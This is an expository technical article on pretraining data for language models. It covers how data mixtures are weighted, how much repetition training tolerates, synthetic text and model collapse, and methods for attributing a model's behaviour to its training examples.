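Once a developer has clean text from the web, code repositories, academic papers and other sources, they must decide how much of each the model should train on. A data mixture is a set of weights, one per source, that add up to one. If code has a weight of 0.2 and training lasts for 10 trillion tokens, the model trains on 2 trillion tokens of code. If the developer has less code than that, the model trains on some of it more than once.

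The obvious default is to use natural proportions, weighting each source by its share of the available text. But a source's size depends on how much people have published, which has little to do with how much of it a model needs. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained billion-parameter models on text from 64 sources and topics in *Olmix*, a study from the development of the Olmo 3 models. Their best mixture matched the performance of natural proportions in about a third as many training steps.

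*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a partial explanation. A model can learn basic skills such as grammar from any source, but specialised skills differ between sources, and the model has limited capacity to divide among them. It may therefore learn less from another page of ordinary web text than from a page from a small specialised source.

Early collections were already divided by source, such as Wikipedia or Reddit. Web crawls have no such divisions, so researchers create them by sorting pages by topic or format, as *Organize the Web* (2025) does.

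### Weights set by hand and by DoReMi

The simplest method is to train models on a few candidate mixtures, keep the best mixture and adjust it by judgement. The Pile, a public collection with 22 sources, uses default weights set by rules of thumb. A thorough search by this method could take thousands of training runs.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, needed only two small models:

1. Train a reference model on the default weights.
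2. Train a second model of the same size. At each step, measure how far its loss on each source exceeds the reference model's. Multiply the source's weight by e raised to that excess, then rescale the weights to add up to one.
3. Average the weights over the whole run and train the large model with them.

Suppose three sources start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The multipliers are 1.65, 1.11 and 1, so the new weights are 44%, 29% and 27%. Subtracting the reference model's loss avoids giving more weight to text just because it is hard for any model to predict, such as a list of serial numbers. Both models have a high loss on such text, so the excess is small and its weight doesn't rise.

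With models of 280 million parameters, DoReMi changed the Pile's weights drastically:

| Source | Default weight | DoReMi weight |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| GitHub code | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| ArXiv papers | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| PubMed Central papers | 10.7% | 0.5% |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the new weights scored 6.5 points higher on average over five tests than one trained on the default mixture, and reached the latter's final score in 2.6 times fewer steps. Training the two small models took 8% of the compute used for the large one. None of the five tests covered code or mathematics, so reducing the share of scientific papers could have done damage that they didn't measure. But the model also predicted text from every source better, including sources whose weights had been reduced. Xie and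 colleagues suggest that very easy and very hard text both need few examples, and that training on other text improves the model's predictions on them.

### Mixing laws

A third approach trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a formula to the results. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, found that such formulas can predict how a model will perform on mixtures that nobody has tried. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, the predicted loss on a test is

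loss = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the weights of the m sources, and c is a value that no mixture can get below. Each a measures how one source affects the test, and a lower a means that the source helps more.

Take two sources, web text and code, and two tests, with invented coefficients:

prose loss = 2 + exp(−1 × web + 1 × code)
code loss = 1 + exp(0 × web − 4 × code)

| Weight of code | Prose loss | Code loss | Average |
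|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.41 | 1.82 | 2.11 |
| 20% | 2.55 | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| 28% | 2.64 | 1.33 | 1.99 |
| 60% | 3.22 | 1.09 | 2.16 |

If code makes up 5% of the available text, natural proportions give an average of 2.11. The average is lowest at about 28% code, but it changes fairly little near that point, so a developer who chose 20% would get an average only slightly higher.

*RegMix* (2024) replaces the formula with a more flexible regression. It trained 512 models, each with nominally one million parameters, on random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile, then used the mixture predicted to be best to train a model with one billion parameters. The method assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays the same at every model size and length of training.

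Researchers disagree about which formula is best and how many runs it takes. Chen and colleagues found that published methods used from 4 to 512 runs and that the best formula depended on the number of runs, which may explain much of the disagreement. They recommend at least three times as many runs as the formula has unknowns, and the formula above has m + 1 unknowns for each test. That formula beat the alternatives in their comparison, but in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* a newer formula produced better mixtures than the original exponential law.

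The mixture that minimizes a fitted formula may not be the best one, because the formula has errors, which may be large near the minimum. Chen and colleagues got better billion-parameter models by adding a penalty for moving away from natural proportions, even though the formula predicted that the resulting mixture would do slightly worse.

Developers also keep adding, dropping and revising sources. Over five such updates, Chen and colleagues kept the relative weights of the unaffected sources and recomputed only the rest. This gave 95% of the gain from recomputing all the weights each time, with 74% fewer small training runs.

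Tuning the mixture weights may not help if someone has already curated the text. Meng and colleagues applied RegMix to the 24 topics of NVIDIA's ClimbMix corpus. At all five sizes tested, models trained on the RegMix mixture predicted held-out ClimbMix text worse than models trained on randomly selected text. That measure favours random selection, but the RegMix models also scored lower on the CORE tests at four of the five sizes, though most of those gaps were smaller than the variation between runs.

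### Marin's Datakit

Datakit, the Marin project's data pipeline, uses the regression approach on a very large scale. As Held describes it, the pipeline started with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. A handful of organisations, including NVIDIA and Hugging Face, had produced most of the text. The team then took four steps:

1. It removed duplicates across all the datasets, which came to 2.33 billion documents and 2.13 trillion tokens.
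2. It removed documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, another 13.66 billion tokens.
3. It sorted the remaining 23.1 trillion tokens or so into 40 topics and five quality bands, making 200 groups. The topics came from merging 5,000 smaller clusters, according to Marin (2026). The quality cut-offs differ for code, prose and mathematics.
4. It trained small models on different weightings of the 200 groups and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the weights.

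Deduplication removed about 8% of the tokens. Held's caption that it removed "most tokens" can be right only if it means most of the tokens the pipeline discarded. The post gives two counts of the small runs, just over 1,000 in the text and 872 in a diagram. Both are higher than the 603 runs that Chen and colleagues' rule would require for 200 groups, although they tested the rule on no more than 24 groups.

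*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Datakit supplied the data for this 535-billion-parameter model, which finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens. Testing directly whether the data proportions were good would require training a second model of the same size on different proportions, and the team had budgeted about 80 days on 768 processors for the first. The training loss cannot settle the question either. Dial notes that an earlier Marin model had a lower loss partly because its mixture contained more code, which is easier to predict. The 535B model's mixture also changed during training, so its final performance reflects more than one set of proportions.

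### How often to repeat

The weights also determine how many times a model reads each source:

passes = weight × training tokens / tokens in the source

If code makes up 5% of the available text and a training run is as long as all that text, giving code a weight of 40% means training on it eight times.

The usual guide to how much repetition is acceptable comes from a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. They found that, for a fixed amount of compute, training for up to about four passes through a dataset worked nearly as well as training on new text. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all.

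Chen and colleagues therefore cap every source at four passes. In the two-source example, if the run were as long as all the available text combined, the cap would limit code to 20% and raise the predicted average only from 1.99 to 2.00. In their own experiments, loosening the cap gave software development a larger share and literature a smaller one. Much of the literature used under a tight cap had apparently replaced more useful text that had reached its limit. The cap worked best when they applied it only to the final choice of weights. Applying it to the small runs as well meant fitting the formula to a narrower range of mixtures.

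By the same standard, DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens are just enough for a run of 15 trillion tokens, at four passes. The same run would need between 11 and 12 passes over FineWeb-Edu, which is more strictly filtered and has 1.3 trillion tokens.

Four passes is only a guide, because the useful number depends on the model and how it is trained. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that larger models overfit more easily when they repeat a small dataset. Developers can adjust the training settings to make repetition less harmful. Mohri and colleagues, whose large models did best on unfiltered text after many passes, tuned weight decay for this purpose. This setting keeps a model's parameters small, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual documents.

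### Small runs that repeat too little

Repetition can also cause developers to choose the wrong mixture from small experiments. Suppose a developer has a billion tokens of excellent text and plans a run of 100 billion tokens. At a weight of 10%, the model will train on the excellent text ten times. In a trial run one-sixteenth as long, the same weight covers only about five-eighths of the text once. A high weight will therefore look better in the trial than in the full run, because the trial doesn't repeat the text enough for it to lose training value.

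Zhou and colleagues measured this with 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles and a large supply of web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, they estimated the best share of web text from a trial with about a sixteenth of the full run's tokens, and the estimate was off by 85 percentage points. When they shrank the Wikipedia set by the same factor, so that the trial repeated it as often as the full run would, the error fell to 10 points.

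This fix takes little compute, but there are alternatives. One is to draw a straight line through the best mixtures from two short runs, which gave an error of 9 points without the fix and used 19% of the full run's tokens instead of about 6%. The fix did worse than the plain trial for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. The evidence for the fix is strongest when the model is fairly large and the budget allows only one trial.

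### Saving the best data for the end

Developers often change the mixture partway through training, switching to a more selective one for midtraining. The original plan for Marin 535B gave about 80% of the tokens to pretraining and 20% to midtraining, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). *Maximize Your Data's Potential* (Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) studied this pattern systematically as "two-phase pretraining" and noted that developers had published little about how mixtures carry over to longer runs and larger models.

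There are three reasons to put the best data last. What a model learns early can fade as it trains on other text, so data near the end of training influence the finished model more. The learning rate is also falling by then (in Marin 535B, to 5% of its peak), which lets the model settle on the patterns in its final data. Good data are also scarce, and spreading them over the whole run would make them a tiny fraction of the data at every stage.

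Experimenting with midtraining also takes less compute. A developer can save a partly trained model, train copies of it briefly on different mixtures and compare the results. Marin used such experiments to choose the final data for an earlier model with 8 billion parameters. The team had not planned that model's phases in advance, and changed the mixture as deadlines shifted and new datasets came out. Some good data is therefore used at the end of training only because it became available late.

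A data mixture introduced late in training can also harm a model. While finishing a 32-billion-parameter model, the Marin team found that the new data contained questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and that a fault in the shuffling program had left the documents poorly mixed. The team replaced both the mathematics data and the shuffling method.

Some methods change the weights more gradually. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss throughout each small run, not just at the end, to predict the best weights at several stages of training. With a billion-parameter model, it beat RegMix over 13 tests, even with a quarter as many small runs. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead re-estimate the effect of each source during the main run. They found that earlier methods performed inconsistently because their estimates of these effects were inaccurate.

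### Weights that fail at full size or on other tests

The best weights can change with model size, even when repetition is controlled. When Xie and colleagues repeated DoReMi with a billion-parameter proxy, most of the extra weight went to OpenWebText, a collection of pages recommended on Reddit, instead of to general web pages. They suggest that several quite different mixtures may be about equally good, in which case the change would do little harm.

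*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that as models grew, the best share of factual text rose and the best shares of mathematics and code fell, apparently because larger models can absorb more facts. A developer who reused the best proportions for a small model would therefore give a large model too little factual text.

*Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that very small proxy runs become inaccurate when developers also want good mathematics and code, because the models have had too little training to show much ability at either. Chen and colleagues found that rankings from million-parameter models correlated at only 0.73 with those from billion-parameter models, compared with about 0.9 for models with at least 15 million parameters. They also noticed that the "million-parameter" model in RegMix's public code had closer to 15 million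 parameters, which may be why it worked.

The choice of tests affects the weights as much as the choice of proxy. Xie and colleagues avoided test scores when setting weights because they saw a risk of overfitting to a particular set of tasks. Datakit and Olmix both use test scores despite that risk. Olmix averages 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, and counts each programming language in its coding tests as a separate task, which gives code more influence over the mixture.

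In the two-source example, counting the code test twice in the average raises the best weight of code from 28% to 40%, although neither the data nor the model has changed. A more accurate mixing law would not remove this effect, since it would only find the best mixture for those tests more precisely.

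## Training text written by models

When good text runs short and repeating it no longer helps, a developer can have a language model, called the generator, write more. Developers do this in three main ways, which differ in what they give the generator to work from.

### Where the text comes from

A developer can have a model write training text from a prompt that gives a topic, an audience and a format. The facts come from whatever the model learned in its own training. Microsoft trained its early phi models, which had under 2 billion parameters, on web pages and textbook-style text of this kind. Cosmopedia, an open collection, contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the model Mixtral. Developers vary the prompts to keep the outputs from repeating one another. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) seeded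 its prompts with keywords from Common Crawl and screened the results only with light rules. Invented facts are hard to catch because there is no source page to compare the text with. The text also inherits the model's biases and gaps in knowledge.

In **rephrasing**, a model rewrites an existing page, for example in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. WRAP introduced the approach for web text in 2024, and Nemotron-CC applied five rewriting instructions to trillions of tokens. REWIRE, the method in *Recycling the Web*, uses a large model to plan and then write new versions of mediocre pages that filters would discard. Generative curation is similar but aims mainly to clean the page.

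When a model generates text from a source page, a developer can check the output against that page. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained their generator with rewards for good writing, faithfulness to the page and usefulness to the model being trained. A rephrased page had to stay close to the original in meaning and be no more than 1.25 times as long. For questions and answers, a small judge model checked whether the page supported the answer. Before this training, the billion-parameter generator gave wrong or unsupported answers 57% of the time. Afterwards, the judge rated 96.1% of outputs faithful, but the generator had been trained on that judge's ratings. A separate check of whether names in the output matched those in the source showed a smaller improvement, with 76% of outputs doing well, up from 62%.

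When answers can be checked automatically, a model writes a problem and a solution, and a program checks the result, for instance by running code against tests or redoing a calculation. The developer discards whatever fails. The check doesn't rely on the model to assess its own work, but it can miss errors. A solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a model that writes both a program and its tests can make the same mistake in both.

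In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used models to turn web pages into word problems with worked solutions. Only 68% of a sample of SmolLM2's outputs had a complete solution, while all of Qwen 3's did, yet SmolLM2's text trained better models. The Hugging Face team attributes this to "template collapse", since 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen outputs opened with the same word. But SmolLM2 had also been fine-tuned on rewriting, and across generators uniform formatting was only weakly correlated with worse results (−0.29). The experiment shows that the word-problem format is useful, but it doesn't show how much checking the answers would add.

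### How much synthetic text works best

Kang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and compared their loss on varied English text. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times sooner at the larger data budgets. The best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%. Textbook-style text alone was clearly worse than web text, and its best share was often below 5% for small models and short runs. The web text was unfiltered, so part of the speed-up may come from rephrasing having cleaned the text, which an ordinary filter could also have done.

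Niklaus and colleagues started from pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had rated highly. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged 12 tests. Web text from DCLM scored 13.77. Of eight older rephrasing instructions, only Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer pairs clearly beat it, at 14.58, while REWIRE's instruction scored 13.72. Those scores come from equal mixtures of synthetic and web text. In the same mixture, all four of the team's own formats beat DCLM, and word problems and tables also beat Nemotron-CC's pairs. Without web text, only word problems beat DCLM:

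| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

When the team varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, scores peaked between 60% and 80%, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The choice of test probably explains much of the difference. The table format added 18.7 points on a reading-comprehension test but lowered the score on HellaSwag, the common-sense test. An average that includes many question-answering tests favours text laid out as questions and answers, while loss on ordinary prose does not.

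DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports the largest of these comparisons, but the company sells data curation and the winning method is its own. Each synthetic dataset made up 40% of its training mixture, and the rest was lightly curated web text. After 180 billion tokens, models with 8 billion parameters scored 56.6 with web text alone, 58.4 with WRAP, 58.6 with Cosmopedia, 61.1 with Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text and 63.7 with BeyondWeb. For BeyondWeb, the company rephrased pages it had selected from DCLM, while its version of WRAP rephrased the lightly curated text. In a separate run of a trillion tokens, filling Cosmopedia's 400-billion-token share took about 15 passes over its 27 billion tokens. The ranking is therefore a fair guide to the finished datasets but a poor guide to the rewriting methods used to make them.

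The studies agree more about how large the generator needs to be. Kang and colleagues found that text from an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but that a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain. Niklaus and colleagues found that one billion parameters were enough for most rephrasing instructions. Using a smaller model means rephrasing takes much less compute. Their finished dataset, FinePhrase, took about 14,700 GPU-hours for 486 billion tokens, while REWIRE took about 352,000 for 400 billion.

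### Model collapse in a bell curve

If models write more and more of the text that later models learn from, errors could build up from one generation to the next. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety "model collapse". It occurs even when a model only has to learn the mean and variance of a normal distribution.

Start with a variance of 1. Draw 100 numbers, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, throw away the old ones and repeat. The fitted variance is

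variance = (1/n) × Σ (number − sample mean)²

This comes out slightly low on average, because the sample mean lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does. As Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, point out, the expected value is (n − 1)/n times the variance of the curve that produced the numbers. With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% a generation:

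| Generation | Expected variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.007 |

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate but does not prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Random errors multiply across generations, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the starting value. The average variance over many runs stays at 1 only because a few runs with very large variances offset the many that shrink.

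Larger samples slow collapse. With 10,000 numbers per generation, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance falls by only about 1% in 100 generations. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) derives an upper bound on the time to collapse, and this bound grows in proportion to the sample size.

When each model is trained on text written by the previous one, rare things disappear first. A word with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100 draws. If it doesn't appear and the next model copies the frequencies in that sample, the word can never return.

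### Replacing real text or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue every 64-token block of the training text, and fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. They repeated this for nine generations. The model fine-tuned on real articles had a perplexity of 34 (lower is better), compared with 115 before fine-tuning. When no real text was kept, perplexity in later generations was 20 to 28 points higher. The ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance declined only slightly.

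The models wrote by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so removes unusual text faster than random sampling would. The set-up was harsh in this respect. The models were also small, and the team fine-tuned them instead of training them from scratch.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected to the assumption that each generation's text replaces the earlier data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size. Loss rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the team added them to the original stories and all the earlier synthetic ones. The larger amount of data does not fully explain this difference,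 because an equally large but fully synthetic dataset still made the models worse, though more slowly.

The mathematics for simple linear models shows why. If data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the second generation adds a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on, so the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this limit. In the bell-curve example, Turgeman and Tirer show that accumulation keeps the expected variance above 1 − 2/n, or 98% of the true value, even if everything added is synthetic.

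Accumulation does not always prevent decline. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. Some researchers also set a stricter standard. *Position* (2025), a paper on the dispute, quotes the view that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. Much of this conflict is about definitions, because the stricter standard counts a model as collapsed if it remains somewhat worse than one trained on real text alone, even if it does not get worse every generation. Kang and colleagues' results do not clearly support either side, since rephrased text did no harm in a mixture but textbook-style text often did.

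### Model-written text in web crawls

Real training resembles accumulating data much more than replacing it. Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, developers combine them with new ones, and people continue to write. The share of model-written text still matters. Turgeman and Tirer prove that estimates eventually reach the true values with any fixed share of fresh real data, even if nobody can tell which data are real. But the estimates get there more slowly once more than half of each new batch is synthetic.

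Recent measurements put new web text near or below that half:

- Pew Research Center found strong signs of AI authorship in about 10% of a random sample of pages from July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Pew Research Center puts the share at more than a third.
- Dolezal and colleagues classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, according to the abstract in drwebdomain.blog's *New Research* (2026).
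- Graphite, which analysed 65,000 web addresses, found that AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024 and have stayed roughly level with them since, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports.

All three rely on detectors, which make mistakes and often count human text edited by a model as model-written. In Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), the method flagged 1.09% of .com pages from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, which gives some idea of the false alarm rate. It flagged about 10% of .com pages from 2026, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, so most of the latter are probably still human work. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* adds that sites behind paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented. None of the figures describes a finished training corpus, because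 filters may remove model-written pages or favour them.

### New information or easier reading

Researchers still disagree about why synthetic text helps. Every fact in a rewritten page comes from the original page or the generator, so the gain must come from the generator's knowledge, a form that is easier to learn, or both.

Several results favour the form. In *BeyondWeb*, simple summaries of web pages led to a score of 46.7, almost the same as Cosmopedia's 47.1, although the summaries came from a smaller generator that only had to condense a page. Larger generators know more, yet they seldom produced better training text. Yu and Xiong tested the question more directly by giving models far less text than they could use, then either repeating it or adding faithful rewrites. For comparison, they trained models on the same total number of tokens of new web text:

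| Model size | Unique source tokens | Repeated | With rewrites | New web text instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 46.8 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |

Repetition had left much of the source text's value unused. Without the faithfulness reward, the rewrites for the smallest model closed only 39% of the gap between repetition and new text, down from 79%. Rewarding the generator for staying faithful to the source should not have helped so much if the benefit came mainly from outside knowledge.

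Whether rewrites are better than new text depends on the test. The 2-billion-parameter model scored higher on HellaSwag with new web text than with rewrites (56.5 to 53.9), but it did better with rewrites on a quiz of everyday knowledge (47.3 to 41.7). The team had also steered the generator towards text related to FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, so some of the gain probably came from practice at answering questions.

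The generators had also learned from far more text than the small corpora they rewrote, and may have passed on some of what they learned. DatologyAI concedes this about an experiment in which a model continued unfinished web pages. None of these studies used a generator trained only on the source text, which would be a cleaner test. Problems with checked answers differ because the check can add information that the generator lacked. If a model solves a problem correctly one time in ten and a program identifies the correct solution, that solution is more reliable than the model's usual output.

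Curating a fixed supply of web text has limits, so Patel and Han consider it crucial to know whether synthetic text can expand a corpus without hurting performance. Kang and colleagues use fitted curves to predict that most mixtures with synthetic text would reach a lower loss than web text alone, even with unlimited data and model size. That would be a lasting gain and not just faster learning. But the curves come from models with at most 3 billion parameters, and the same experiments suggest that larger models tolerate less synthetic text.

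## Estimating which examples affect a model

Training experiments can show that a batch of rewritten pages improves a model, but not which pages were responsible. Data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. Researchers usually start by asking how the model would differ if an example had been left out of the training data.

The direct way to measure how a training example affects a model is to remove the example, retrain and compare the two models, a method called leave-one-out. Doing this for every document in a corpus of a billion would take a billion training runs. The results would also be hard to interpret, because two models trained on identical data differ by chance, usually by far more than the effect of removing one document. Practical methods therefore estimate the effect from far fewer runs, often just one.

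### Dividing credit among sources

Retraining is feasible when there are only a few large sources to compare. Suppose a developer has three, A, B and C, and trains a model on every combination:

| Sources | None | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 80 |

A and B overlap heavily. Either one alone adds 20 points, but adding the other brings only two more. C is useless alone but helps in combination.

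Leave-one-out compares the full set with each pair. Removing A costs 6 points, removing B costs 6 and removing C costs 8, so C ranks first. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings, instead averages what each source adds over every order in which the sources could arrive:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 6 | 4 |
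| B, A, C | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| Average | 13 | 13 | 4 |

The Shapley values add up to the full gain of 30 points, while the leave-one-out figures add up to only 20. Which ranking to use depends on the decision. A developer who has to drop one source should use the leave-one-out ranking and drop A or B. Someone dividing a payment among the suppliers would do better with Shapley values, because A and B get less credit under leave-one-out when each can replace the other.

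In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou applied the idea to individual training examples under the name Data Shapley (*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, 2026). An exact calculation needs a training run for every possible subset of the examples, or 2ⁿ runs for n examples (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, *Bergson*, 2026). With 30 examples, that is more than a billion runs.

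### Influence functions

An influence function avoids retraining. It calculates what would happen if an example counted very slightly less, and extends that effect in a straight line to removing the example altogether. The method comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the usual formula for the influence of a training example z on a query z′, which is a test case whose loss someone wants to explain:

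influence = ∇L(z′)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It has one number per parameter, showing how quickly the loss rises as that parameter increases.
- ∇L(z′) is the same for the query. The raised T means that the formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, after H⁻¹ has adjusted one of them.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the other examples hold the parameters in place, and removing one example moves them little. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, takes this into account.

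Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the query's loss from removing z. A positive estimate means z helped.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the number it predicts every time. Its training data are 100 measurements that average 4, twenty of which are 10s, and its loss is half the squared error. The best value for the parameter is the average, 4. For a query with a true value of 3, the gradient is 4 − 3 = 1. For one of the 10s, it is 4 − 10 = −6. H is 1 for this loss, so the influence is −6, and removing one 10 should lower the query's loss by about 6/100, or 0.060. Refitting the model without that 10 lowers the query's loss by 0.059.

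The estimate fails for all twenty 10s together. Their influences add up to a predicted fall in loss of 1.2, which is impossible because the loss started at only 0.5. The real fall is 0.375. The straight-line estimate is reliable only close to the original dataset.

For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers approximate it. Gradient similarity leaves out H and compares the two gradients directly. EK-FAC approximates H for each layer using smaller matrices, and TrackStar uses compressed gradients. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but developers rarely train neural networks that far. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates, so the result no longer matches the effect of leaving an example out.

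### Datamodels, TRAK and the standard test

A datamodel predicts a model's output directly from the list of examples it was trained on. Researchers train many models on random subsets, record an output such as the loss on one query, and fit a linear regression:

predicted output = b + the sum of the weights of the examples in the subset

The weights are the attribution scores. For the three sources, a regression on all eight results gives b = 52.5 and weights of 13, 13 and 4, which here equal the Shapley values. It predicts 78.5% for A and B together and 69.5% for A and C. The real figures are 72% and 74%, so the regression ranks the pairs in the wrong order. A sum of separate weights cannot represent the overlap between A and B. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) instead fits nonlinear datamodels, which preserve more of these joint effects.

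Datamodels need a great many training runs, but TRAK estimates a datamodel from a few trained models, as *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains. TRAK replaces the network with a simpler problem in which each example's effect is easy to calculate, uses random projections to compress each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, and averages the results over the trained models.

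The standard test of any attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all the same size, for instance by dropping 1% of the examples each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the query.
3. Use the attribution method to predict each of those losses, usually by adding up scores.
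4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A correlation of 1 means that the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means that it was no better than guessing.

The score measures how well a method predicts the effect of removing data, not how fairly it divides credit. Over the three pairs of sources, the leave-one-out figures would get a perfect 1 and the Shapley values −1.

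### How accurate the estimates are

For years, the best methods for deep networks had low scores on this test. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, changed that by computing the influence function exactly. It saves the state of the model during training, then works backwards through every step to find how the query's loss would respond to a small change in each example's weight. The random starting values and the order of the data stay fixed, so only the choice of data can change the result. For an instruction-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses after random removals of 1% of the data, while older methods did no better than guessing.

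Quirke and colleagues reproduced the result with their own software. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on different subsets and averaged the scores over 50 queries:

| Method | What it draws on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | a few stages of training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | the final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

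MAGIC's accuracy falls as the share of removed data grows towards 20%, for the same reason that the estimate failed for the twenty 10s. Each query also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so explaining a thousand outputs would take the compute of several thousand training runs. Because MAGIC needs the intermediate states of training, an outsider who can download only a finished model cannot use it to study pretraining.

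Some of the error in methods that need less compute is avoidable. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow the training run but assume a simple update rule, although developers almost always use a more complicated one called AdamW. They tested the estimates against the effect of removing an example from a single training step. Using AdamW's rule in the estimates raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.83 for GPT-2 at an intermediate learning rate. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Errors also grow with the number of training steps after the removal, which is a problem for studying long pretraining runs.

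Another approach is to learn the attribution scores. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes AirRep, which represents each text as a list of numbers optimised for attribution. AirRep beat LoGra, a leading gradient-based method, on all four datasets tested with a small Qwen model.

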